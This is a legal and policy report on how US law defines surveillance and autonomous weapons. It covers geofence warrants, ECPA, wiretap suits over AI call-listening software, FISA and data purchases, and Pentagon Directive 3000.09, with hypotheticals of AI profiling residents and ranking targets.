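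The Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026, that a geofence warrant is a search. Such a warrant specifies a place and a time instead of a suspect, and police obtained one after a robbery at a Virginia credit union in May 2019. Google's Location History feature, which hundreds of millions of people had switched on, could then place a phone within about 20 metres every two minutes. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes how Google gave police more information about fewer users at each step. It began with anonymous data on phones within 150 metres of the credit union and ended with names, including Okello Chatrie's, and about two hours of his movements. Google had developed this protocol itself, according to *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy,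 2026).

The Court held, 6 to 3, that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal little and that users chose to turn the feature on. Justice Elena Kagan answered that two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they do not give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the data as Chatrie's own "papers and effects", without asking what privacy he could expect.

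The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which had split 7 to 7 on whether there was a search at all. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the warrant invalid because no judge supervised the later steps, in which police learned more about particular people. The Court also left unclear whether police may ask a company to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase. State courts have disagreed about that, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

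Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith, and that Google had since moved location histories from its servers to users' phones. A geofence warrant served on Google would now yield nothing. He was probably right on both points, though many other apps still collect locations. The majority's description of "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars" on a company's servers as private materials may matter more for ECPA. The description was not part of the holding, but it leaves little constitutional support for the 180-day rule.

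### Congress under pressure

Congress has changed ECPA fastest when investigators wanted the change. In October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act redefined the pen register, which until then had to be attached to a telephone line. The new definition covers any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", but not the contents of a message. Some judges had already applied the old definition to email, so the amendment confirmed a reading that prosecutors had been using. It also raised a new question about whether a web address counts as addressing information or contents, because it can show what someone is reading as well as which computer they contacted.

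The same Act removed storage from the definition of a voice call, so voicemail, which Congress had specifically protected from interception in 1986, came under the weaker rules of the Stored Communications Act.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a lawsuit over a 2013 warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored in a Dublin data centre. Microsoft refused to comply, and in 2016 the Second Circuit agreed that the Stored Communications Act did not reach data abroad. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress overrode the Second Circuit's reading by inserting the CLOUD Act into a spending bill. The Act requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored, and it lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send their demands directly to American companies.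 The Court then dismissed the case as moot.

### AI that listens to calls

Wiretap law became a problem for AI companies when they began selling software that listens to phone calls. Call centres use it to transcribe what customers say and suggest replies to staff, and some restaurants use it to take orders. Callers have sued the vendors as eavesdroppers, often under the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which requires everyone on a call to consent. The federal Wiretap Act generally requires consent from only one party, and a business that installs the software has presumably consented.

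A party cannot eavesdrop on its own call, so AI vendors usually argue that they are only a tool of the business using them. Older California cases support both sides. In 1975 a state appeals court held that a person who tapes their own call is not a wiretapper, but in 1985 the California Supreme Court allowed a suit against someone who had listened on a second telephone at a wife's request. An AI vendor serves one of the people talking, as the tape recorder did, but it is also another party with its own interests, as the listener was.

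Judges have developed two tests for deciding whether a vendor is part of the business or an eavesdropper. Under the extension test, the vendor counts as part of the business unless it uses the calls for its own purposes. Under the capability test, a vendor that could use the calls for its own purposes may be an eavesdropper, even if it never does.

The best-known AI case is *Ambriz v. Google*. Misael Ambriz alleged that Google used its Cloud Contact Center AI to wiretap his call to Verizon. The court dismissed his first complaint because California exempts telephone companies and their agents, according to FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not*. He refiled with other callers, and on February 10, 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the suit proceed. She adopted the capability test from an earlier case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) reported. Under that test, it was enough to allege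 that Google could use the calls, even without proof that it had trained a model on them.

One argument for this test is that California's statute has a separate clause for people who use what they have overheard, which would be nearly redundant if only those who used the information counted as eavesdroppers. Callers also cannot know, when they first sue, what a vendor does with recordings. But almost any company that processes data for others could in principle exploit it. Taken literally, the test makes vendors of ordinary transcription and telephone software potential eavesdroppers, even when a vendor has promised its customers not to use the calls for its own purposes.

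Other trial judges in California have followed Lin. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test to ConverseNow, whose voice assistant answers calls for Domino's and other restaurants, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A San Diego judge did the same that November in a suit against Invoca, a call-analysis company, while acknowledging that courts were split. These rulings let the suits continue without deciding whether any vendor broke the law.

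The Ninth Circuit has been less receptive. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, decided in July 2025, it ruled against a customer who had used the shoe company's website chat. The law firm Fisher Phillips reported that there was no proof the outside vendor had read her messages or tried to, even if it could have. The ruling does not directly contradict *Ambriz*, because the capability test determines whether a vendor is an outsider, while *Gutierrez* concerned whether the outsider did anything. The cases were also at different stages. The *Ambriz* plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, while the *Gutierrez* plaintiff needed evidence. Still, *Gutierrez* suggests that suits that survive on capability alone may fail later.

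In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello (2025) expects them to fail sooner. A month after *Gutierrez*, the Ninth Circuit held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that routine website tracking had not caused the kind of concrete harm required to sue in federal court. Aiello reasons that a caller may not have suffered such harm if a vendor merely could have misused the call. "Collapse" is too strong, because the Invoca ruling came afterwards. But a federal judge dismissed *Thele v. Google* on similar grounds in July 2026. The plaintiffs complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, but they could not identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint.

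The vendor won an Illinois case for a different reason. A dental patient sued the telephone company RingCentral because its AI transcribed and analysed her calls. In January 2026, the judge accepted that secret listening was a real injury but dismissed her claim under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider acting "in the ordinary course of its business". RingCentral sells an "AI-powered business communications platform", so the judge treated listening with AI as part of its ordinary business. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect the ruling to push plaintiffs towards states with their own wiretap laws.

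If other courts accept the Illinois reasoning, companies will gain some control over what the federal statute forbids, because the exception will expand with what they choose to sell. Similar marketing can hurt them in California. In a pending suit over orders at Chipotle, the plaintiff quotes the privacy policy of SoundHound, the AI vendor, as evidence that the company uses conversations for its own purposes. Another complaint targets Granola, a meeting notetaker that captures sound from the user's computer and advertises that no visible bot joins the call. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, observe that plaintiffs are adjusting their complaints as early defences succeed. The SoundHound plaintiff brought only state claims, probably to stay in state court, where the rules on harm can be looser.

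### Proposed repairs

In March 2026, the legal publication Lawfare and two centres at Georgetown University marked ECPA's fortieth anniversary with a series of papers, *Installing Updates to ECPA*. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes requiring a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to disclose content, regardless of its age or whether anyone has opened it. The proposal would also let defendants exclude content that the government obtained in violation of the Fourth Amendment or certain parts of the statute, and it would define a new category of "processing services", partly with AI in mind. That term is technology-neutral, so judges would have to decide which new products it covers.

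In *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, Cooper (2026) proposes ways to reduce the differences between the law's three parts. Police can currently get addressing data more easily during transmission than they can get comparable data from storage, and Cooper would raise the standard for data in transmission to match the one for stored data. He would also give emails the Wiretap Act protections that Congress reserved for speech in 1986, including the right to exclude illegally intercepted messages from a trial. Providers would get an explicit right to challenge orders under the Stored Communications Act.

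Other papers in the series propose a chapter of federal law on phone locations, limits on searches through millions of users' data for an unknown suspect, and adjustments to the CLOUD Act. One suggests appointing a "data proxy" to object on behalf of cloud customers when a court bars the provider from telling them about a demand for their data.

By 2024, attempts to reform the Stored Communications Act had failed for a decade, according to McCutcheon. Most of the 2026 proposals would make investigators' work harder, so they lack the law enforcement support that helped the 2001 and 2018 amendments pass quickly.

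## What counts as surveillance when a government analyses data it already holds or buys?

ECPA mainly regulates how the government obtains messages and records. It puts few limits on what officials do with them afterwards, which mattered less when people had to do all the reading.

Suppose an analyst at one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies asks a language model to write profiles of 100,000 residents of an American city. The analyst gives it phone locations bought from a data broker, the residents' public social media posts, and files the government already holds, including emails that some residents exchanged with foreigners under surveillance. The model identifies each phone's owner from where the phone stays overnight, then writes a page on each resident's job, religion, friends and apparent political views. Nobody taps a line or breaks into an account to do this, and the agency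 suspects almost none of the residents of wrongdoing.

### Four ways to acquire information

FISA, a 1978 law, generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting "electronic surveillance" for intelligence purposes. Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines that term in four parts. A "US person" is, roughly, a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company.

| What the government acquires | Main conditions | Only where a person reasonably expects privacy and police would need a warrant? |
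|---|---|---|
| Contents of a wire or radio communication of a particular, known US person in the United States | The government intentionally targets that person | Yes |
| Contents of a wire communication to or from anyone in the United States | The acquisition happens in the United States, and no party consents | No |
| Contents of a radio communication | The acquisition is intentional, and the sender and all intended recipients are in the United States | Yes |
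| Information from any other source | The government installs or uses a surveillance device in the United States for monitoring | Yes |

All four parts of FISA's definition of "electronic surveillance" concern acquiring information. None covers reading or sorting information the government already has, or drawing conclusions from it. The definition is otherwise broad. "Contents" includes the identity of the parties and even the existence of the communication, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*, an archived manual page. FISA's meaning differs enough from the everyday one that the Congressional Research Service (2008) stopped using "electronic surveillance" as a general term for bugging.

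Compiling the 100,000 profiles is probably not electronic surveillance under FISA. Apps recorded the phone locations for private companies, and the agency bought a copy. The posts are public. The government already had the emails and does not acquire them again by analysing them. The Pentagon also maintains that FISA does not cover purchases, according to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, filed in support of Anthropic.

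A lawyer for the residents could argue, using the last row of the table, that the agency is using an electronic device to monitor people and ends up with facts it did not have before, such as someone's religion. But "acquire" would then cover drawing conclusions from evidence, and the residents would still have to show that police would need a warrant to do the same thing.

FISA does regulate some analysis through separate rules. Section 702, added in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the FISA court approves general procedures once a year. Some of these foreigners write to Americans, so agencies also obtain Americans' emails, which officials call incidental collection. The procedures limit how staff may query this data, and FISA defines a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve communications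 of or about US persons. If the analyst typed in the residents' names, that would be 100,000 queries, each needing a justification. If the model read the whole collection and picked out the residents, the agency might argue that nobody had used a term to search for any of them.

### What "pen register" and "relevant" came to mean

Twice in the 2000s, the FISA court let the government collect records about very large numbers of people because later analysis might find the few records that mattered.

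After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, collect internet and telephone metadata in bulk without a court's approval. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme. The administration then sought approval from the FISA court.

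In July 2004, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that FISA's pen register provisions allowed the NSA to collect internet metadata in bulk. The definition of a pen register had been widened in 2001, and she found nothing in it that limited collection to one person's communications. The government also had to certify that the information was relevant to a terrorism investigation. She accepted that nearly all of it would concern innocent people, but reasoned that the NSA needed the whole collection to find the terrorists' messages. The public could not read her opinion until 2013.

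In May 2006 the FISA court accepted similar reasoning for telephone records. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the government demand business records "relevant" to an authorized investigation, and phone companies began giving the NSA daily records of a large share of the calls made in the United States. Analysts looked at very little of this data, and in 2012 they started searches from fewer than 300 numbers. The court did not issue an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme until August 2013, after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had revealed it. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the section's main drafters, objected that Congress had modelled it on ordinary subpoenas and that no grand jury could have demanded so many records.

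Secrecy had also kept the ordinary courts from ruling. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Snowden's documents included an order to Verizon. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the NSA had its records.

In *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided in May 2015, the Second Circuit held that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Judge Gerard Lynch reasoned that records must be relevant to a particular investigation, and that building a general store of data for future searches does not meet that requirement. The government argued that Congress had endorsed its reading by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. Lynch replied that Congress could not have endorsed a secret interpretation that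 many of its members did not know about.

Less than a month later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. It requires that each demand for business records, and each use of a pen register under FISA, be based on a "specific selection term", such as a person's name or a phone number. The Act undid both of the FISA court's interpretations. The interpretation of "relevant" had lasted nine years, and the public had known about it for the last two.

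ACLU and CDT expect the government to make a similar argument for AI, that it needs a vast dataset because a model may find hidden patterns in it. The 2015 Act would make that argument harder when the government compels a company to produce records, but an agency that buys the data does not need to show relevance.

### When has the Pentagon "collected" something?

In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, and added "not wittingly". Astral Codex Ten attributes the answer to officials' habit of using "collecting" to mean searching a database, not filling it. Clapper later also claimed he had been thinking of a different programme, so this is only one possible explanation.

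The Pentagon's rules had long supported a narrow definition of surveillance. Its 1982 intelligence regulation treated information as collected only when an employee received it for use in official duties, and electronic data only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore store intercepted messages for years without "collecting" them.

A 2016 manual replaced this definition. Under the manual, information counts as collected when an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The few exceptions include reports from other intelligence agencies and web pages that an employee views without saving. The Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General approved the new definition without a vote in Congress.

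Under the 1982 wording, the agency might not have collected the phone locations behind the 100,000 profiles until the model turned them into something readable, so the analysis could have triggered the rules. A lawyer could even have argued that the agency never collected the profiles no employee opened. Under the 2016 wording, the agency collected the locations when the broker delivered them. That closes the loophole, but the profiling then happens after collection, when the manual's limits are looser. Staff must tailor their queries to the agency's mission and avoid retrieving irrelevant information about Americans as far as practicable.

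The agency could probably justify receiving the data. The manual lets it intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans, which includes anything the public can buy, if it reasonably believes this is necessary for one of the department's functions. ACLU and CDT add that an agency buying a worldwide dataset may not regard its collection of Americans' data as intentional, but it could hardly say that about profiles of people in an American city. The notes on political views would be the hardest part to defend, because the manual forbids collecting information about Americans solely to monitor speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

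### Congress overrides the FISA court

The FISA court has sometimes refused to extend a legal definition. The government can require help with Section 702 collection only from an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 the term covered telephone companies, email services, cloud storage companies and other communication providers with access to people's messages. One company objected that its service fell outside the definition, and in 2022 the FISA court agreed. The court that hears FISA appeals upheld the ruling in 2023 and left it to Congress to fill any gap. The published opinions conceal what the company does, but The New York Times reported that the company was a data centre.

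The government lost in 2022, perhaps because the judges also heard from a company with a reason to argue for the narrower reading. The judges in 2004 and 2006 heard only from the government.

Congress sided with the government in April 2024. The definition now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions as dwellings, community facilities, places that serve food and public accommodations such as hotels. Read literally, the new wording could cover an office landlord or a firm that repairs routers. Goitein (2026) testified to Congress that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The Justice Department had told Congress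 that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the 2022 case, but a later Attorney General could abandon that policy without any change to the statute.

### Section 702 lapses, but collection continues

The 2024 law kept Section 702 in force only until April 20, 2026. Congress passed two short extensions, the second by 261 to 111 in the House, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported. To win Wyden's support for the second, Senate intelligence committee leaders agreed to ask the administration to declassify a March 17 FISA court opinion, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

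Democratic support then collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The House refused another extension on June 11, and Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

Collection has continued anyway. The FISA court approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps such approvals in effect until they expire. Companies must still comply. The approval probably runs out on March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration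 to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary", which would return part of the question to the President's interpretation of presidential power.

In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore Section 702, and some members wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled this by November 18, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) reported that a coalition of 27 groups wrote to oppose the plan. Many critics want Congress to require a warrant before officials search the data for information about Americans. This rule would govern analysis, and would protect the residents in the example only where the model used Section 702 data.

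### Data for sale

Commercially available information is personal data that anyone, including a government, can buy. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) forbids a phone company to volunteer its customers' records to the government. It does not forbid the company to give them to a private business, or a data broker to sell them to the government. The maker of a weather app may not be covered by ECPA at all. X-Mode, a location data company, paid app developers to include its tracking code and sold the data it collected to military customers, among others. Its sources included a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The NSA and other parts of the Pentagon have bought records of internet traffic that can show which websites Americans visit.

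According to a January 2021 memorandum from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the agency keeps the phone location data it buys from inside the United States in a separate database, which staff may search with approval from the agency's own officials. By then, it had given that approval five times in two and a half years. Under a 2024 policy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, agencies are to limit their collection of sensitive personal data "to the maximum extent feasible", but only as far as is consistent with their missions. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

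The Fourth Amendment might require more of agencies that buy data. But the Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone location records, too narrow to cover purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that intelligence work may be a "special need" that doesn't require a warrant, or that a seller may consent to the sale without asking the people whose data it is.

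*Chatrie*, the 2026 geofence ruling, weakens part of this position. Brokers get much of their data from apps, and the ruling protects users even if they accepted an app's terms. But Google was responding to a warrant, while brokers sell willingly to many customers, so the government can still argue that it bought only what any business could buy. If courts reject that argument, FISA's definition of electronic surveillance may also cover more, since three of its four parts depend on whether police would need a warrant.

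Even if the purchase is lawful, writing the profiles could be a separate search, though courts disagree. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Section 702* that the FISA court has held four times that an FBI query of Section 702 data is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that in February 2025 a federal trial judge in New York became the first to hold that such queries require a warrant. That case, *Hasbajrami*, is on appeal. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit ruled on Baltimore police's filming of much of the city from aeroplanes. People appeared only as dots, but the court held that using the footage was a search because police could deduce people's identities and movements from it. That reasoning fits a model that matches anonymous phones to homes, although Baltimore made its recordings itself rather than buying them.

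The table classifies each step of the example. The row for ordinary speech is a judgment about how most people would use the word "surveillance".

| Standard | Buying the locations | Gathering public posts | Using government files | Writing the profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA | Probably not electronic surveillance | Not electronic surveillance | No new acquisition, but querying rules apply to Section 702 data | Probably not electronic surveillance |
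| Fourth Amendment | Unsettled | Probably not a search | Courts disagree about Section 702 queries | Unsettled |
| Pentagon manual, 2016 | Collection, if the agency can show a need | Collection once saved, if the agency can show a need | Not collection if another intelligence agency supplied them | Not collection, but limits on queries apply |
| Ordinary speech | Arguably surveillance | Surveillance if systematic | Depends on the use | Mass surveillance |

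### Is the existing law enough?

Some commentators think the law is right to focus on how the government gets information. CSIS argues that officials do not need a warrant to read what the government already lawfully holds. For example, an FBI agent investigating tax fraud can get the suspect's returns from the tax authorities without a warrant.

Wittes (2026), in his Lawfare column *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but says that "mass surveillance", which the company bans, has no settled meaning in American law. He argues that a ban on analysing large datasets about people would cover studies of disease or the economy, and might even stop the military from checking where Americans live in an area it is considering bombing. He would limit "surveillance" to covertly acquiring data, including by lawful means. Under his definition, the agency in the example might be conducting surveillance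 when it secretly buys the locations, but not when the model writes the profiles.

The tax example supports CSIS's argument less than it seems to. The government already holds people's tax returns, but since 1976 Congress has generally required a judge's order before the FBI can get one for a criminal investigation unrelated to taxes. CSIS may be right about what the Fourth Amendment requires today, but that does not settle what Congress should allow.

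The main reply to both arguments is that the rules on acquisition worked partly because analysis took so much labour. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about GPS tracking that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." If an analyst needed one working day for each profile, 100,000 profiles would occupy about 400 analysts for a year. No agency would assign that many analysts to people it did not suspect. Astral Codex Ten describes a dissident who avoids a keyword search by never writing their own name. A language model can find the dissident's messages by their meaning, and could give every citizen a score for "presumed loyalty". EPIC (2026) warned that the government wants to use AI on data from brokers and Section 702 data.

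Even before language models arrived, the need for human labour was no longer a complete safeguard against surveillance. The border agency already uses software to flag drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious, according to ACLU and CDT. But as analysis gets cheaper, an agency has less need to choose whom to investigate, and its mistakes multiply. If the model in the example assigned the wrong phone to one resident in a hundred, 1,000 people would have a stranger's movements in their files.

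Wittes's objection still makes a general ban on analysis unattractive, because such a ban would stop too much harmless work. Congress could instead regulate searches for particular people, as it did for the FBI's use of Section 702 data. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 as the approval rules tightened, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

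## Who decides what an autonomous weapon is?

Congress defined surveillance in FISA, but it has passed no general definition of an autonomous weapon and no ban on such weapons. American commanders must follow the law of war with every weapon, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but that law has no special category for machines that choose targets. The working definition comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal order that Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

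On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the department 90 days to update the directive again and required it to review the text every year. The deadline was September 3, but no new text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read.

The directive sorts weapons into categories and requires extra approval for some of them. People sometimes mistake it for a ban on "killer robots", but Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

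### Who picks the target

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can watch and override. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may still find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator and control the timing of its shots, as long as a person decides what to attack. For example, a missile that chases an aircraft chosen by the pilot who fired it is semi-autonomous.

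Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who picks the target, so a fairly simple machine can be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s.

Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander might satisfy it beforehand by choosing the area, time and kind of target.

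### Review, exemptions and waivers

Suppose a company offers the Army a drone that searches for enemy artillery and attacks it without supervision. The Army must first classify the drone. If it classifies it as semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode, the special review never takes place.

If the drone counts as autonomous, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the drone will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish its attack within the planned time and area. Lawyers also do a preliminary review. Before the Army can field the drone, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for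 research. By then there should be test results, trained operators and a full legal review. A later change to the drone's algorithms or intended targets can require a new approval if it substantially alters the risks.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they target objects and not people
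- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, though not the legal review.

Congress has left these rules to the department but requires it to report on them. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act also requires the department to report waivers.

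| Part of the system | Who can change it or set it aside | How fast | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, exemptions and the human judgment standard | The secretary or deputy secretary, sometimes on the President's orders | As soon as one of them signs, though drafting usually takes months | Notice within 30 days after the change |
| Senior review of a particular weapon | The deputy secretary, by waiver | At once, in an urgent need | Notice of the waiver |
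| How the department reads "select" or "appropriate" | The department's lawyers and commanders | At once | Possibly nothing |
| The reporting duties | Congress, by passing an act | Usually months or years | Not applicable |

The third row matters most in daily practice. A Pentagon lawyer could reinterpret the directive without changing its text, as Roosevelt did with the wiretapping law in 1940. No law would clearly require anyone to tell Congress about the new interpretation.

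### A gun in automatic mode

The US Navy mounts a radar-guided gun, the Phalanx, on its ships to shoot down incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves the crew little time to decide what to do. In automatic mode the gun searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, identifies which are threats and fires, though the crew can stop it.

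The gun is the easiest of the three test cases. It selects and engages targets without further intervention, so it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack. The United States has therefore used autonomous weapons for decades. Just Security suggests that the American military does not currently authorize fully autonomous weapons, but it means offensive ones, and the department has never directly confirmed even that.

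The exemption for targeting objects can cover attacks that endanger people, since an aircraft is an object that may have people in it. During a 1996 exercise, the crew of a Japanese destroyer fired its Phalanx gun, which shot down the American plane towing the practice target. The crew had not chosen the plane as a target. Both airmen ejected safely.

### A drone that loses its radio link

An operator sends an armed drone towards enemy tanks, and jamming cuts the connection before the drone arrives. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not respond to lost communications by choosing targets that no operator has selected. Whether the drone breaks that rule depends on which targets the operator had selected before the link failed.

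If an operator marks one tank on the screen and the drone continues towards it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells the drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a valley, the drone selects the target and is autonomous. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones somewhat like the first to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets, but the drones could keep adjusting their course after losing the signal.

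The directive allows an operator to choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but does not settle how close together its members must stay for the group to remain specific. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who launches a drone swarm at a formation that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be 10 kilometres from where the scout saw it, perhaps near other tanks that the commander knew nothing about. A drone that hunts for the original tanks follows the commander's selection in one sense, but it has to decide for itself which tanks those are.

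"Engage" is also ambiguous here. A person starts the engagement if it begins when the operator launches the drone, but the machine starts it if it begins with the final dive.

Some weapons fit both definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to attack only what an operator selects. Anduril, an American weapons company, has described its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under one supervisor, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. If such a drone counted as semi-autonomous because of its instructions, a commander could change its category by changing the instructions. The exemption from senior review seems to guard against this, since it covers only semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, but someone still has to decide whether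 a capability that the software blocks counts as an autonomous mode.

Outsiders may be unable to tell which category a drone was in, even after an attack. A UN report in 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Experts also disagree about Russia's V2U drone. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says that Russia has come closest to a drone that performs a whole mission by itself, but that nobody has fully managed it.

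### A model that ranks targets

Suppose a language model reads drone footage, intercepted messages and reports from informants, then gives an officer a ranked list of targets. The officer spends ten seconds approving or rejecting each one, a rate of 360 an hour, and someone else fires at the approved targets.

On paper this is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer selects every target. The directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to suggest targets to an operator. The 2012 version defined target selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged", and a ranking does not determine that. The model may not be part of a weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply to it.

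But if one suggestion in twenty is wrong, the officer has to catch 18 mistakes an hour, with only ten seconds to check each suggestion. That is too short to look through the evidence behind it. The officer also sees only what the model put on the list, so the model has already done most of the selecting, and the officer's approval may add little beyond a person to hold responsible. The directive sets no error rate, minimum review time or number of rejections that would help determine whether this satisfies "appropriate levels of human judgment."

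Bondar and Mande argue that the definition should cover any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands many weapons at once. They are right that the lethal decision increasingly happens in that command software rather than in the drone that carries it out. However, their definition would cover this model only if the army removed the officer, because they too exclude systems in which a human operator intervenes.

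The meaning of "operator" could become the next problem. The directive describes the operator as a person, but it was probably written with someone at a console in mind. In this example, the officer who approves the target never touches the weapon, and the soldier who fires it may know nothing about how the model chose the target. If an AI agent passed the officer's decision to the weapon and adjusted the plan on the way, identifying the operator would be even harder.

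### Three definitions from outside the Pentagon

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no generally agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Three proposed definitions show how wide the disagreement is.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, adopted a broad definition in 2021. It covers any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The user knows the general profile that will trigger a strike, but not exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The definition includes the ship's gun and even some mines. The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

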